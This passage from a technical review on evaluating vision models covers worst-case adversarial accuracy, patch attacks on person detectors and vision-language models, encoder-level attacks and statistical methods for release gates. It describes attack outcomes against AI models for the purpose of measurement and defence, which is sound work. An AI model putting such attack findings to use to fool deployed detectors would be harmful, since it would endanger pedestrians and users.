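| Typical adversarially trained model | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

The first model's accuracy averages 43% over the four attacks, more than twice its robust accuracy of 18.5%. FAB didn't fool it on any extra images, so a tester who used only FAB would have thought the defence was perfect.

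Most of the benefit came from using several different attacks. In the main results for these models, the per-image rule lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points compared with the strongest single attack. But the strongest attack varied from model to model, and relying on the wrong one could greatly overstate robustness. One model's accuracy was 89% under APGD-CE and zero under APGD-DLR.

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. It became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews later work that corrected some of AutoAttack's results, including a newer attack that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. Other researchers broke a family of defences that use an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it. Earlier tests had handled the generator's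 randomness incorrectly and so overrated these defences. An AutoAttack score is therefore best read as the result of one test on a given date. Talluri still compares a faster screening method against AutoAttack.

### One worst-case number for each threat model

When the threat model is fixed, a single worst-case number is the right summary, because the specified attacker can choose the most effective attack. Results for weaker attacks can help developers find out why a model fails, but they don't make the model safer.

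Carlini and colleagues argue that it isn't meaningful to compare a defence against slight changes to every pixel with a defence against large changes to a few pixels. A score that combined results under different threat models would have to make such comparisons, and also account for how likely each attacker is and how much harm each could do. Carlini and colleagues point out, for example, that few people have a financial motive to make a self-driving car crash, whereas many want to get spam past a filter.

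Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) show in *MultiRobustBench* how much a combined score depends on how the results are combined. They tested 16 defended models on CIFAR-10 with 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each), including small pixel changes, colour shifts and slight distortions of shape.

Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so they divided each model's accuracy under an attack by that of a small reference network trained specifically to withstand it. If $\text{acc}(h,P)$ is the accuracy of model $h$ under attack $P$ and $\text{acc}^*(P)$ is the reference network's accuracy, the two scores are

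$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \underset{P}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P}\ \frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

The best average score was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. The reference network's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so even the model that scored 3.30 classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under at least one attack. Random guessing among the ten classes would get 10% right. Dai and colleagues concluded that researchers had improved average robustness, but every model did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

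The two scores also favour different models. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. Dai and colleagues traced the decline to one type of attack, which stretches the image like a rubber sheet. Neither score could have identified this attack, because the average rose and the drop in the worst-case score did not show which attack caused it. A buyer concerned only about printed-patch attacks would learn little from either score.

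These were small networks on small pictures, and none had trained against every attack in the test. Talluri reports a similar pattern for ten leading CIFAR-10 models in 2026. Averaged over several kinds of attack, their robust accuracy was 12.3 points below the usual score, which covers only one kind. Their lowest result was 23.5 points below it. (Talluri's abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but the detailed results put that gap at 11.2.)

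The evidence on foundation models is patchier. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, on questions about pictures. Llama was less accurate on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack. The comparison used one type of attack, so the models could rank differently under another.

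The one good reason to combine several kinds of attack is that, under the specification, the same attacker can choose among them. They then belong to one threat model, and the per-image rule applies to the whole set. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined three kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 images, each with a different limit on how the attacker may change the pixels. One limits the change to any single pixel, and the others limit the total change in different ways. Their training method produced a model that withstood all three kinds of attack on 47.0% of images, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

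They also found that simpler ways of training against several kinds of attack at once can leave a model strong against one kind and weak against another. The combined number is the right measure of how the model holds up against this attacker, but the developer needs the three separate results to see which weakness to work on.

### Adversarial patches on people

Even within one threat model, a success rate may not show what the system does when it fails. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested patches designed to stop a model from finding the wearer. They compared six object detectors with five small vision-language models that can draw a box around a person. They made one patch for each model and placed it on the middle of the person in every test picture.

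A person counted as found if the area shared by the model's box and the correct box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

Any square on someone's chest hides part of the person, so some failures may have nothing to do with the pattern on the patch. To separate the two effects, Liang and colleagues first covered the same area with a plain grey square. They then counted only the pictures in which the model still found the person. If $G$ is that set of pictures, the conditional attack success rate is

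$$\text{cASR} = \frac{\text{number of pictures in } G \text{ where the patch makes the model miss the person}}{\text{number of pictures in } G}$$

They sorted the failures by whether the model gave no box, a box on the patch, or a box somewhere else. The table shows the results for seven of the models as percentages of $G$. The familiar pictures are new pictures from the same collections used to make the patches. The street pictures come from Waymo's self-driving cars.

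| Model | Pictures | Success rate | No box | Box on patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | Familiar | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| | Street | 86.1 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| YOLO-World (detector) | Familiar | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| | Street | 25.3 | 22.4 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector) | Familiar | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| | Street | 62.1 | 8.8 | 16.6 | 36.7 |
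| InternVL3-2B | Familiar | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| | Street | 35.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Familiar | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| | Street | 15.4 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Familiar | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| | Street | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 38.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Familiar | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| | Street | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.3 |

On familiar pictures, attack success rates ranged from 18.2% to 78.3% for the detectors and from 9.2% to 57.7% for the vision-language models. A developer who replaces a detector with a vision-language model therefore can't assume the new system will be harder to fool.

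GDINO-Tiny's overall rate barely changed between the two sets of pictures, but when it failed, it usually gave no box on familiar pictures and a wrong box on street pictures.

InternVL3-2B is more striking because its overall rate improved, from 57.7% to 35.4%. Wrong boxes made up only 1% of $G$ on familiar pictures, where nearly all its failures were missing boxes, but nearly 31% on street pictures. Liang and colleagues consider wrong boxes more dangerous because the rest of the system receives a normal-looking answer and may be unable to tell that it is wrong.

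This result needs care because InternVL3-2B found people in only 27.6% of street pictures even with no patch. Its street results rest on the 305 pictures, out of 999, in which it found the person behind the grey square. With a sample of that size, chance could move the 35.4% by about five points either way, which is too little to explain the change. The larger problem is that these 305 pictures are the ones that are easy for this model. A lower attack success rate does not make the model safe if it misses most pedestrians without an attack.

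I also doubt that a missing box is always the safer failure. A system can detect the error if it already has reason to expect someone there, for example because a user asked a robot to find a particular person. But an automatic braking system can't distinguish a missing box from an empty road. A box on the patch might even be less harmful, since the patch is on the person and the car may still brake. However, the box is smaller than the person, so a car that judges distance from box size would overestimate how far away the person is. The evaluator has to work out which of the three types does the most harm in their product, and the report should give all three.

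The rates also depend on how the request to find the person is worded. Across four wordings, InternVL3-2B's rate on familiar pictures ranged from 28.0% to 57.7%. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest rate of all the models, 9.2%, with the wording used to make its patch, but another wording raised it to 42.7%. An evaluator should therefore test the wording that the product will use.

The failure rate also depends on the required overlap. When Liang and colleagues raised the overlap from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL-2B's rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, because most of its boxes were only roughly in the right place. InternVL3-2B's rate rose by only five points, since a missing box fails at any threshold. A rough box may be enough to make a car slow down, but a robot arm that has to avoid someone's hand needs a more accurate one.

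Liang and colleagues added the patches to the pictures with software and never printed or photographed one. Creases, distance and poor light might make a real patch less effective. They also assumed that the attacker had full access to the model. On the other hand, they made only one patch for each model, with a single aim, and a determined attacker could try many. The rates are useful for comparing how these models fail, but a carmaker can't tell from them how often a person in a patterned shirt would fool its cars.

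### Attacks on a shared encoder

Many products use the same public image encoder, so an attacker can prepare an attack on the encoder without knowing what the products do. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage this could cause. They trained two simple components on top of a small version of DINOv2, one to classify pictures and the other to outline the objects in them. They then tested three attacks that each changed the pictures very slightly.

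| | Classification accuracy (%) | Outline score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Attack aimed at classification | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Attack aimed at outlining | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Attack aimed only at the encoder | 0.1 | 11.6 |

The attack on the encoder damaged each task almost as much as the attack designed for that task. A similar attack on CLIP cut its accuracy on ImageNetV2, where it had looked very robust to natural shifts, from 56% to 0.03%. In PaliGemma, a vision-language model, a similar attack on the image encoder alone also cut accuracy on open-ended questions from 76.9% to 41.6%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, perhaps because a model can guess many of those correctly even with little information from the image.

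The same DINOv2 system was very robust to ordinary image changes. Pulfer and colleagues tried 11, including blur, JPEG compression and rotation, and classification accuracy never fell below 87.9%. The attack aimed at classification can defeat the system every time, but an evaluator who averaged that result with the other 11 would get a score of about 86%.

A finished product's vulnerability to attack depends on how its developer adapted the encoder. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders to classify photographs, then attacked the resulting classifiers using only the public encoders. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under attack on a ten-class test.

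| Encoder | No fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

An attack built against the public encoder usually still works after LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning changed the encoder enough to defeat most of these attacks.

That result seems to favour full fine-tuning, but the evidence on natural shifts favours LoRA. The CLIP model that Hwang and colleagues tested lost far more accuracy on unfamiliar images after full fine-tuning than after LoRA. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't prove that every developer faces this trade-off. But they suggest that a developer could improve one kind of robustness at the expense of the other, and a score that averaged the two might not change.

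Full fine-tuning also protects only against an attacker who lacks the finished product's weights. An attacker who has them can attack the product directly, so the evaluator needs a separate test for that case. Attacks prepared on one family of encoders worked only occasionally on another, so a buyer who uses several products has some reason to choose encoders from different families. Pulfer and colleagues also note that resizing or flipping the altered picture can undo their attack, which limits its use outside the laboratory.

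### What an attack can't prove

A successful attack proves that a model can fail on that image, but a model that withstands every attack tried may still fail under a stronger one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. One ImageNet model classified 63.4% of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 27.6% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 27.6%.

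Certified methods approach the problem from the other side. They prove mathematically that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer on a particular image. The share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds is a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy after every attack tried}$$

In one of Croce and Hein's results, the two bounds nearly meet. The model reads small black-and-white images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range. The model's developers proved that it withstands every such attack on 93.32% of the test images, and it still classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack. The true figure must lie between these two, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain in doubt.

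Few models have such a tight pair of bounds. When Carlini and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, most certified methods worked only on networks designed for them, and the best methods could certify robustness only to slight changes in ImageNet images. Models without certificates often appeared far more robust, but the evidence was that attacks had failed, which is less reliable than a certificate.

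A certificate also covers only the images that the developers checked and only the stated kind of change to them. It doesn't extend to the next picture the camera takes, and a proof about small pixel changes doesn't cover a patch, a tilted camera or fog. The software that produces the proofs can be wrong too. Talluri's review cites a test that found bugs in three established verification programs.

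The carmaker's illustrative specification required the detector to find 95% of people wearing a patch "after every patch tried". If the detector finds 91%, it has failed, and no further testing can change that. If it finds 97%, it has met the release gate, but a stronger patch that wasn't tried might still bring it below 95%.

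## How far a worst-case number can be trusted

Splitting results by condition leaves fewer test images for each condition. A small sample can miss a real failure, and picking the worst of many results can make a harmless condition look dangerous. Benchmark papers seldom deal with either problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review which found that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

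### When a condition shows no failures

Suppose a detector finds all of 100 pedestrians in fog. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the miss rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

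By the statistical rule of three, a model with no failures in 100 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of failure-free trials needed: 29 to show a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A specification with 40 conditions and a 1% limit in each therefore needs about 12,000 trials with no failures.

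Smaller tests prove much less. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which checks an automated evaluation procedure, found no false admissions among 20 components and correctly reported the false-admission rate as at most 13.9%, not as zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a language model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of producing none in a 313-prompt test.

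In practice, 300 trials per condition is too few, because a good detector will often fail a test that allows no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. A fairer test has more trials and allows some misses. With 2,000 trials and up to 12 misses allowed, the same detector would pass about 79% of the time, and one exactly at the 1% limit would pass about 4%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans test sizes similarly, starting from a true failure rate of about half the limit. At 2,000 trials per condition, testing 40 conditions would take 80,000 trials.

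Results close to the limit are even harder to confirm. The carmaker's hypothetical new detector found 99.6% of pedestrians on unlit roads at night, just above the 99.5% minimum. If the 99.6% came from 1,000 encounters, the detector missed four people, and its true miss rate could be as high as 0.9%. The minimum allows only 0.5%, so the test hasn't shown that the detector meets it.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Three hundred video frames from one foggy drive are closer to one trial than to 300. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) analyses a speech recognition dataset with 4,282 audio clips but only 105 speakers. Averaging the clips for each speaker made the intervals much wider, and the evidence that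 race and gender interacted in their effect on errors disappeared. An evaluator should therefore count drives or patients, not frames or image patches.

Testing more conditions makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by chance. If a detector's true miss rate were exactly 1% in all 40 conditions, it would still get through 299 trials without a miss in about two of them. If the carmaker releases the detector only when all 40 conditions pass, the chance of a wrong release is still at most 5%, because any unsafe condition would have to pass its own test. But if the carmaker approves whichever conditions passed and excludes the others, unsafe conditions could more easily enter the operating domain by chance. Keeping the chance of any wrong approval below 5% would then take 666 trials without a miss per condition, or about 26,600 in total.

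### The largest of many drops

The largest of many measured drops is, on average, bigger than the true drop, because chance has usually inflated it. The test by Saxena and colleagues of 42 mild corruptions on 869 questions is a convenient size for working out how much this matters.

Suppose that none of the 42 corruptions has any real effect, but that each changes whether the model is right on a random 5% of the questions, with gains and losses equally likely. If $q$ is the share of changed results and $N$ the number of questions, the standard error of the measured drop is

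$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05}{869}} \approx 0.0076$$

or 0.76 percentage points. The average drop would be zero. But the largest of 42 independent drops is, on average, about 2.2 standard errors above zero, which is 1.7 points. A model that these corruptions didn't harm at all would typically appear to have a weakness of that size.

This estimate is somewhat high. All 42 drops share the same clean result, so they tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the expected largest drop would be 1.2 points. Mild corruptions also changed about 3% of results in the real test, not 5%, which would reduce the estimate from 1.7 points to about 1.3.

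Saxena and colleagues found that each model's largest drop under mild corruption was between 6.1 and 10.8 points, far more than chance would produce. Small differences between models are less reliable. A drop of 8 points requires at least 8% of results to change, so its standard error is at least 0.9 points. The two best models, with largest drops of 6.1 and 6.3 points, are effectively tied.

Chance matters more for a second measure in the same paper, the share of mild corruptions that are "benign", or lower accuracy by no more than one point. With a standard error of 0.76 points, about four of 42 harmless corruptions would exceed that limit by chance, or about two if only 3% of results changed. The best model on this measure, Molmo2-8B, had four corruptions over the limit. At least one was a real weakness, but some of the others may be noise. A test would need about 4,500 questions for a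 one-point drop to be three times its standard error.

Sampling variance may partly explain why stronger corruption sometimes did less harm, although Saxena and colleagues argue that it can't because they fixed the random seeds. Fixed seeds make each corrupted image reproducible, but the questions are still a 20% sample of a larger set. If severity made no difference, the results at three levels would be out of the expected order five times in six, so some of the reversals they counted probably come from corruptions that did little harm at any level.

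The same bias affects comparisons between groups of people. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated a model that was 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, with 50 people in each. In a test like that, the lowest group will typically score around 65%. They showed that common measures of inequality between groups, including the gap between the best and worst, are too large on average. One remedy is to measure the variance between groups and subtract the part that sampling would produce. If $Y_k$ is the measured accuracy in group $k$, $\sigma_k$ its standard error and $K$ the number of groups, the corrected variance is

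$$\text{Var}(Y_1,\dots,Y_K) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the test data, does not remove the bias by itself. In 1,000 simulations where all the groups were equally accurate, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals for this variance never contained the true value, zero. Redrawing also adds noise. After Lum and colleagues corrected for both the bias and this added noise, the intervals contained the true value more than 99% of the time.

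### Checking whether a bad result is real

The easiest way to reduce noise is pairing, which means testing the model on the same images with and without corruption. If a model is 88% accurate on one set of 869 images and is then tested on a different set of corrupted images, the standard error of the drop in accuracy is about 1.6 points. Pairing reduces it to 0.76 points in the example above, about the same effect as quadrupling the number of images.

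The standard test for paired results is McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where the outcome changed. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses it to compare robot models. If a shift has no real effect, new failures and new successes should be equally likely. In the simulated-kitchen tests by Wang and colleagues, turning the camera by up to 6° produced 21 new failures and 6 new successes. If the two were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only 0.6% of the time.

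However, they tested 12 conditions. With 12 independent tests and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm even if no shift has any effect. With 42 tests the chance is 88%. There are three common corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 12 must reach 0.05/12, or about 0.004.
- **Holm** starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/12, then the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of even one false alarm.
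- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged conditions. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/12$, then flags the first $k$.

Applying McNemar's test to the published counts gives these results:

| Correction | Flagged | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | All three levels of blur, camera turns of up to 6° and 10°, medium and large changes in starting position |
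| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5 | All three levels of blur, camera turn of up to 6°, large change in starting position |
| Holm | 3 | Medium and strong blur, large change in starting position |
| Bonferroni | 3 | The same three |

*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) found a similar pattern after planting biases in test data and searching for them. Holm flagged almost the same cases as Bonferroni, while Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted biases but raised many more false alarms. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) nevertheless recommends Benjamini–Hochberg for reporting which of many tests are significant. In safety work, it makes sense to use Benjamini–Hochberg to choose which conditions to retest, because missing a real failure is usually worse than running an unnecessary retest. A public claim that a model fails in a particular condition should meet the stricter standard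 of Holm or Bonferroni.

A condition isn't necessarily safe just because no test flags it, as the wide interval for the smallest camera turn showed. For a release gate, the evaluator has to show that the result is above the minimum, so a lack of evidence counts against the system.

Adjusting for multiple tests also doesn't correct the size of the drop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns that effects selected as discoveries tend to be overestimates even after correction, and recommends confirming them on new data. Saxena and colleagues left about 3,500 questions from the same benchmark unused, so they could easily retest the few worst corruptions on those questions and get estimates free of the selection bias. When there are no new data, the evaluator can use intervals that account for the selection, such as those Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026)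 developed in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

Sometimes fresh data don't exist. Herlihy and colleagues used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that included only six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race, age and sex had fewer than 25 patients.

Pooling methods estimate each group's result partly from its own data and partly from the other groups. The simplest version, empirical Bayes, moves each result towards the overall average. If $Z_g$ is the measured result for group $g$, $\sigma_g$ its standard error, $\bar\mu$ the overall average and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the groups' true results, the estimate is

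$$\hat\mu_g = \bar\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}\,(Z_g - \bar\mu)$$

Suppose a cancer detector finds 90% of cancers overall, and its true detection rate varies between scanners with a standard deviation of 4 points. On a rare scanner it finds 19 of 25 cancers, or 76%, with a standard error of about 6 points. The fraction in the formula is then 16/(16 + 36) = 0.31, and the pooled estimate is 90 − 0.31 × 14 = 85.7%. If the same 76% came from 400 cancers, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the estimate 77.7%.

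Herlihy and colleagues replace the overall average with a regression. Their model estimates how race, age and sex each affect performance across all the groups. It also adds a separate term for each group, so that a group with plenty of data can depart from the general pattern. A penalty keeps these terms small unless the data support them. This method and empirical Bayes were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

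Pooling alone may not help much. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 answers each. The typical error was 8.2 points when each type was estimated separately. Moving the estimates towards a common average barely reduced this error, while their best method cut it to 5.9 points. Most of the gain came from extra information, such as how often earlier models had answered each question correctly. A carmaker could similarly use its older detectors' results on the same images.

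All these methods assume that the other groups, or the extra information, are a good guide to the group in question. Kawano and colleagues note that the assumptions matter most in small groups, which rely most on borrowed information. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school assessments, found that for groups averaging about two students per state, heavy pooling increased the error when the other groups differed from them.

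This is a serious problem for safety because a group may be in the test because someone suspects it is different. If the rare scanner reduces detection to 76%, pooling hides most of the failure, and the estimate of 85.7% would pass a minimum of 85%. When Herlihy and colleagues applied their method to speech recognition, it moved the estimated error rates of extreme groups towards the average, including the rate for Black men, for whom the systems made the most errors. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more data, but a release gate should depend on the group's own results.

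Pooling also can't correct a biased sample. Kawano and colleagues simulated an evaluation in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely as others to enter the sample. Collecting more labels didn't remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Fog images that a carmaker collected only after drivers reported near misses would have the same problem.

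### Is the worst case just another single score?

The minimum score is also a single number, and it depends entirely on one condition. In VLM-RobustBench, that condition was sixfold enlargement, which many products would never apply to an image. A critic could reasonably say that the minimum exaggerates the importance of an absurd or very rare condition, just as the average hides an important one.

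There are several compromises between the two. The table compares them for three invented models, each tested in ten equally weighted conditions.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in each condition (%) | 30, 88, 90, 92, 93, 94, 95, 95, 96, 97 | 60, 62, 64, 95, 96, 97, 98, 99, 99, 100 | 85, 86, 86, 87, 87, 87, 87, 88, 88, 89 |
| Average | 87.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Minimum | 30.0 | 60.0 | 85.0 |
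| Second-lowest result | 88.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 |
| Average of the worst three | 69.3 | 62.0 | 85.7 |
| Geometric mean | 83.3 | 85.2 | 87.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 77.0 | 83.3 | 87.0 |

Suppose that model C's only low score is 30%, on upside-down images, which a camera bolted to a car won't produce, and that model D's low scores are for rain, fog and night. A carmaker should prefer C, even though D's lowest score is higher.

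The second-lowest result is an example of a low quantile, which ignores a fixed share of the worst conditions. It ranks C above D and even E. But C's second-lowest result would still be 88% if its accuracy in its worst condition fell from 30% to zero, so this measure can hide a complete failure.

The average of the worst three is a conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of how bad results are in the worst share of cases. For accuracies $A(c)$ in conditions with weights $w_c$ that add up to 1, the CVaR for the worst share $\alpha$ is

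$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_t \left\{\, t - \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_c w_c\, \max\bigl(0,\ t - A(c)\bigr) \right\}$$

For model C with $\alpha = 0.3$, the maximum is at $t = 90$ and equals 90 − (0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 2)/0.3 = 69.3. *PRBench* (2025) gives the equivalent formula for losses in its benchmark of image classifiers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses CVaR to measure how classifiers perform under the most harmful of many random changes to an image.

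CVaR partly answers the objection about rare conditions. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that CVaR equals the average under the worst permitted change to the conditions' weights. No condition can count for more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight, so with $\alpha = 0.1$, a condition that makes up one encounter in a million can count for at most one in 100,000.

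CVaR can also hide poor performance in fog if it averages over too large a share of encounters. Detector A, from the earlier example, found 40% of pedestrians in fog, which made up 2% of encounters, and 95% elsewhere. Its CVaR for the worst 10% of encounters is 84%, because four-fifths of those encounters are in clear conditions. For the worst 2% it is 40%. Like any other threshold, $\alpha$, which sets this share, needs to be fixed before testing. CVaR also hides how failures are spread within the worst share, since scores of 30, 88 and 90 have the same average as 69, 69 and 70.

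Geometric and harmonic means include every condition, but low scores reduce them more than they reduce an ordinary average. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for video generation, uses a geometric mean for this reason. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same ordinary average as 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so *VAHBench* raises very low scores to a small fixed value, and all scores below that value then count the same. High scores in some conditions can still make up for a failure in another. Model D, for example, has a better geometric mean than model C although it does badly in three conditions.

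A harmonic mean can depend mostly on a few results. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark that scores coding agents with a harmonic mean. The worst ten of its 498 tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of an agent's score. Limiting the penalty for very poor results changed the rank of six of the eight agents.

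The method of combining scores often makes little difference when models have similar strengths and weaknesses. *ATLAS* (2026) combined three scores for each of 26 language models and found that ordinary, geometric and harmonic means ranked the models almost identically. Using the minimum score produced a slightly different order.

None of these summaries shows which condition a model fails in. If model C's 30% were in fog instead of on upside-down images, every number in its column would be the same, but the carmaker's decision would probably change. It is better to leave absurd conditions out of the specification and judge each of the others against its own required accuracy. CVaR is a reasonable way to rank the models that pass, as long as the report also names the worst conditions. CVaR is also less sensitive to chance than the lowest result. If ten conditions had the same true accuracy,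 the lowest result would be about 1.5 standard errors too low on average, and the average of the worst three would be about 1.1 too low.

### Conditions nobody included

Every number so far describes conditions that someone tested. Statisticians can partly estimate what a test has missed, using a method they first applied to counting species. If many of the species in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed others. To estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, the Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 14 kinds of failure each occurred once in 2,000 test drives, the chance that the next drive will reveal a new kind is about 0.7%.

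In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. Their method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as it is low enough. They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%.

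The guarantee covers only failures that could have occurred in the test. The test cases must come from the same mix of situations as real use, or from a mix that differs from it in a known way. If the mix differs, the method gives more weight to situations that are rarer in the test than in use, and that weight must have a limit. A situation that occurs in use but never in the test would need an infinite weight. A carmaker that tests only in countries without snow could run a million more drives there and still have no bound on how often its detector will miss a pedestrian in snow.

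## Deciding whether and where to deploy

Once a carmaker has a result and an error margin for every condition, it has to decide whether to release the detector. It can require the detector to pass in every critical condition, or it can let good results in some conditions make up for bad results in others.

### Release gates and expected cost

A release gate is a minimum result that a system must meet in a given condition before deployment. If $L(c)$ is the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy in condition $c$, and $m(c)$ is the minimum, the rule is

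$$\text{release only if } L(c) \ge m(c) \text{ for every critical condition } c$$

No result elsewhere can compensate for a failed gate. Expected cost does allow compensation, because it adds up the harm from all conditions.

Minimizing expected harm and meeting the release gates can lead developers to prioritize different improvements. The carmaker's hypothetical new detector found 97% of pedestrians in both clear daylight and fog, and its expected harm was 0.040 per encounter. Fog contributed only 0.006 of that, because so few encounters happen in fog. Raising the clear-daylight result from 97% to 98% would reduce expected harm by 0.007, more than eliminating every miss in fog would. A team trying to minimize expected harm would therefore work on clear daylight instead of fog, but the release gates would require it to work on fog, where the detector falls below the minimum.

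Gates are appropriate when an error can kill or permanently injure someone and the people at risk differ between conditions. They are also appropriate when a requirement is derived from a safety target for the whole system, like Pai's limit for missed airport signs, because the derivation fails if the model exceeds the limit in even one condition.

Setting gates still requires judging how harmful each error is. The illustrative specification's 99.5% requirement in fog comes from judging a miss there to be ten times as harmful as one in clear daylight. If the ratio were five, the same rule would require 99%.

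Minimizing expected harm is the better rule when errors are minor, reversible and affect the same people. If software sorts a hospital's X-rays so that urgent ones are read first, and a radiologist reads all of them the same day, the hospital can reasonably accept more false alarms on one scanner in exchange for fewer on another.

A gate should depend on what would happen without the system, and it should be strictest where the system replaces someone's attention. Strict gates can keep useful systems off the road. A strict gate for darkness would have blocked the pedestrian braking systems that IIHS studied, although they reduced crashes overall. Such a gate is too strict for automatic braking, because a system that does nothing in the dark leaves an attentive driver no worse off than before. It is much easier to justify for a system that does the driving, since the driver may have stopped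 watching the road by the time it fails.

As with subgroups, the carmaker can use both rules, first applying the gates and then comparing the expected cost of the systems that pass.

### After a failed gate

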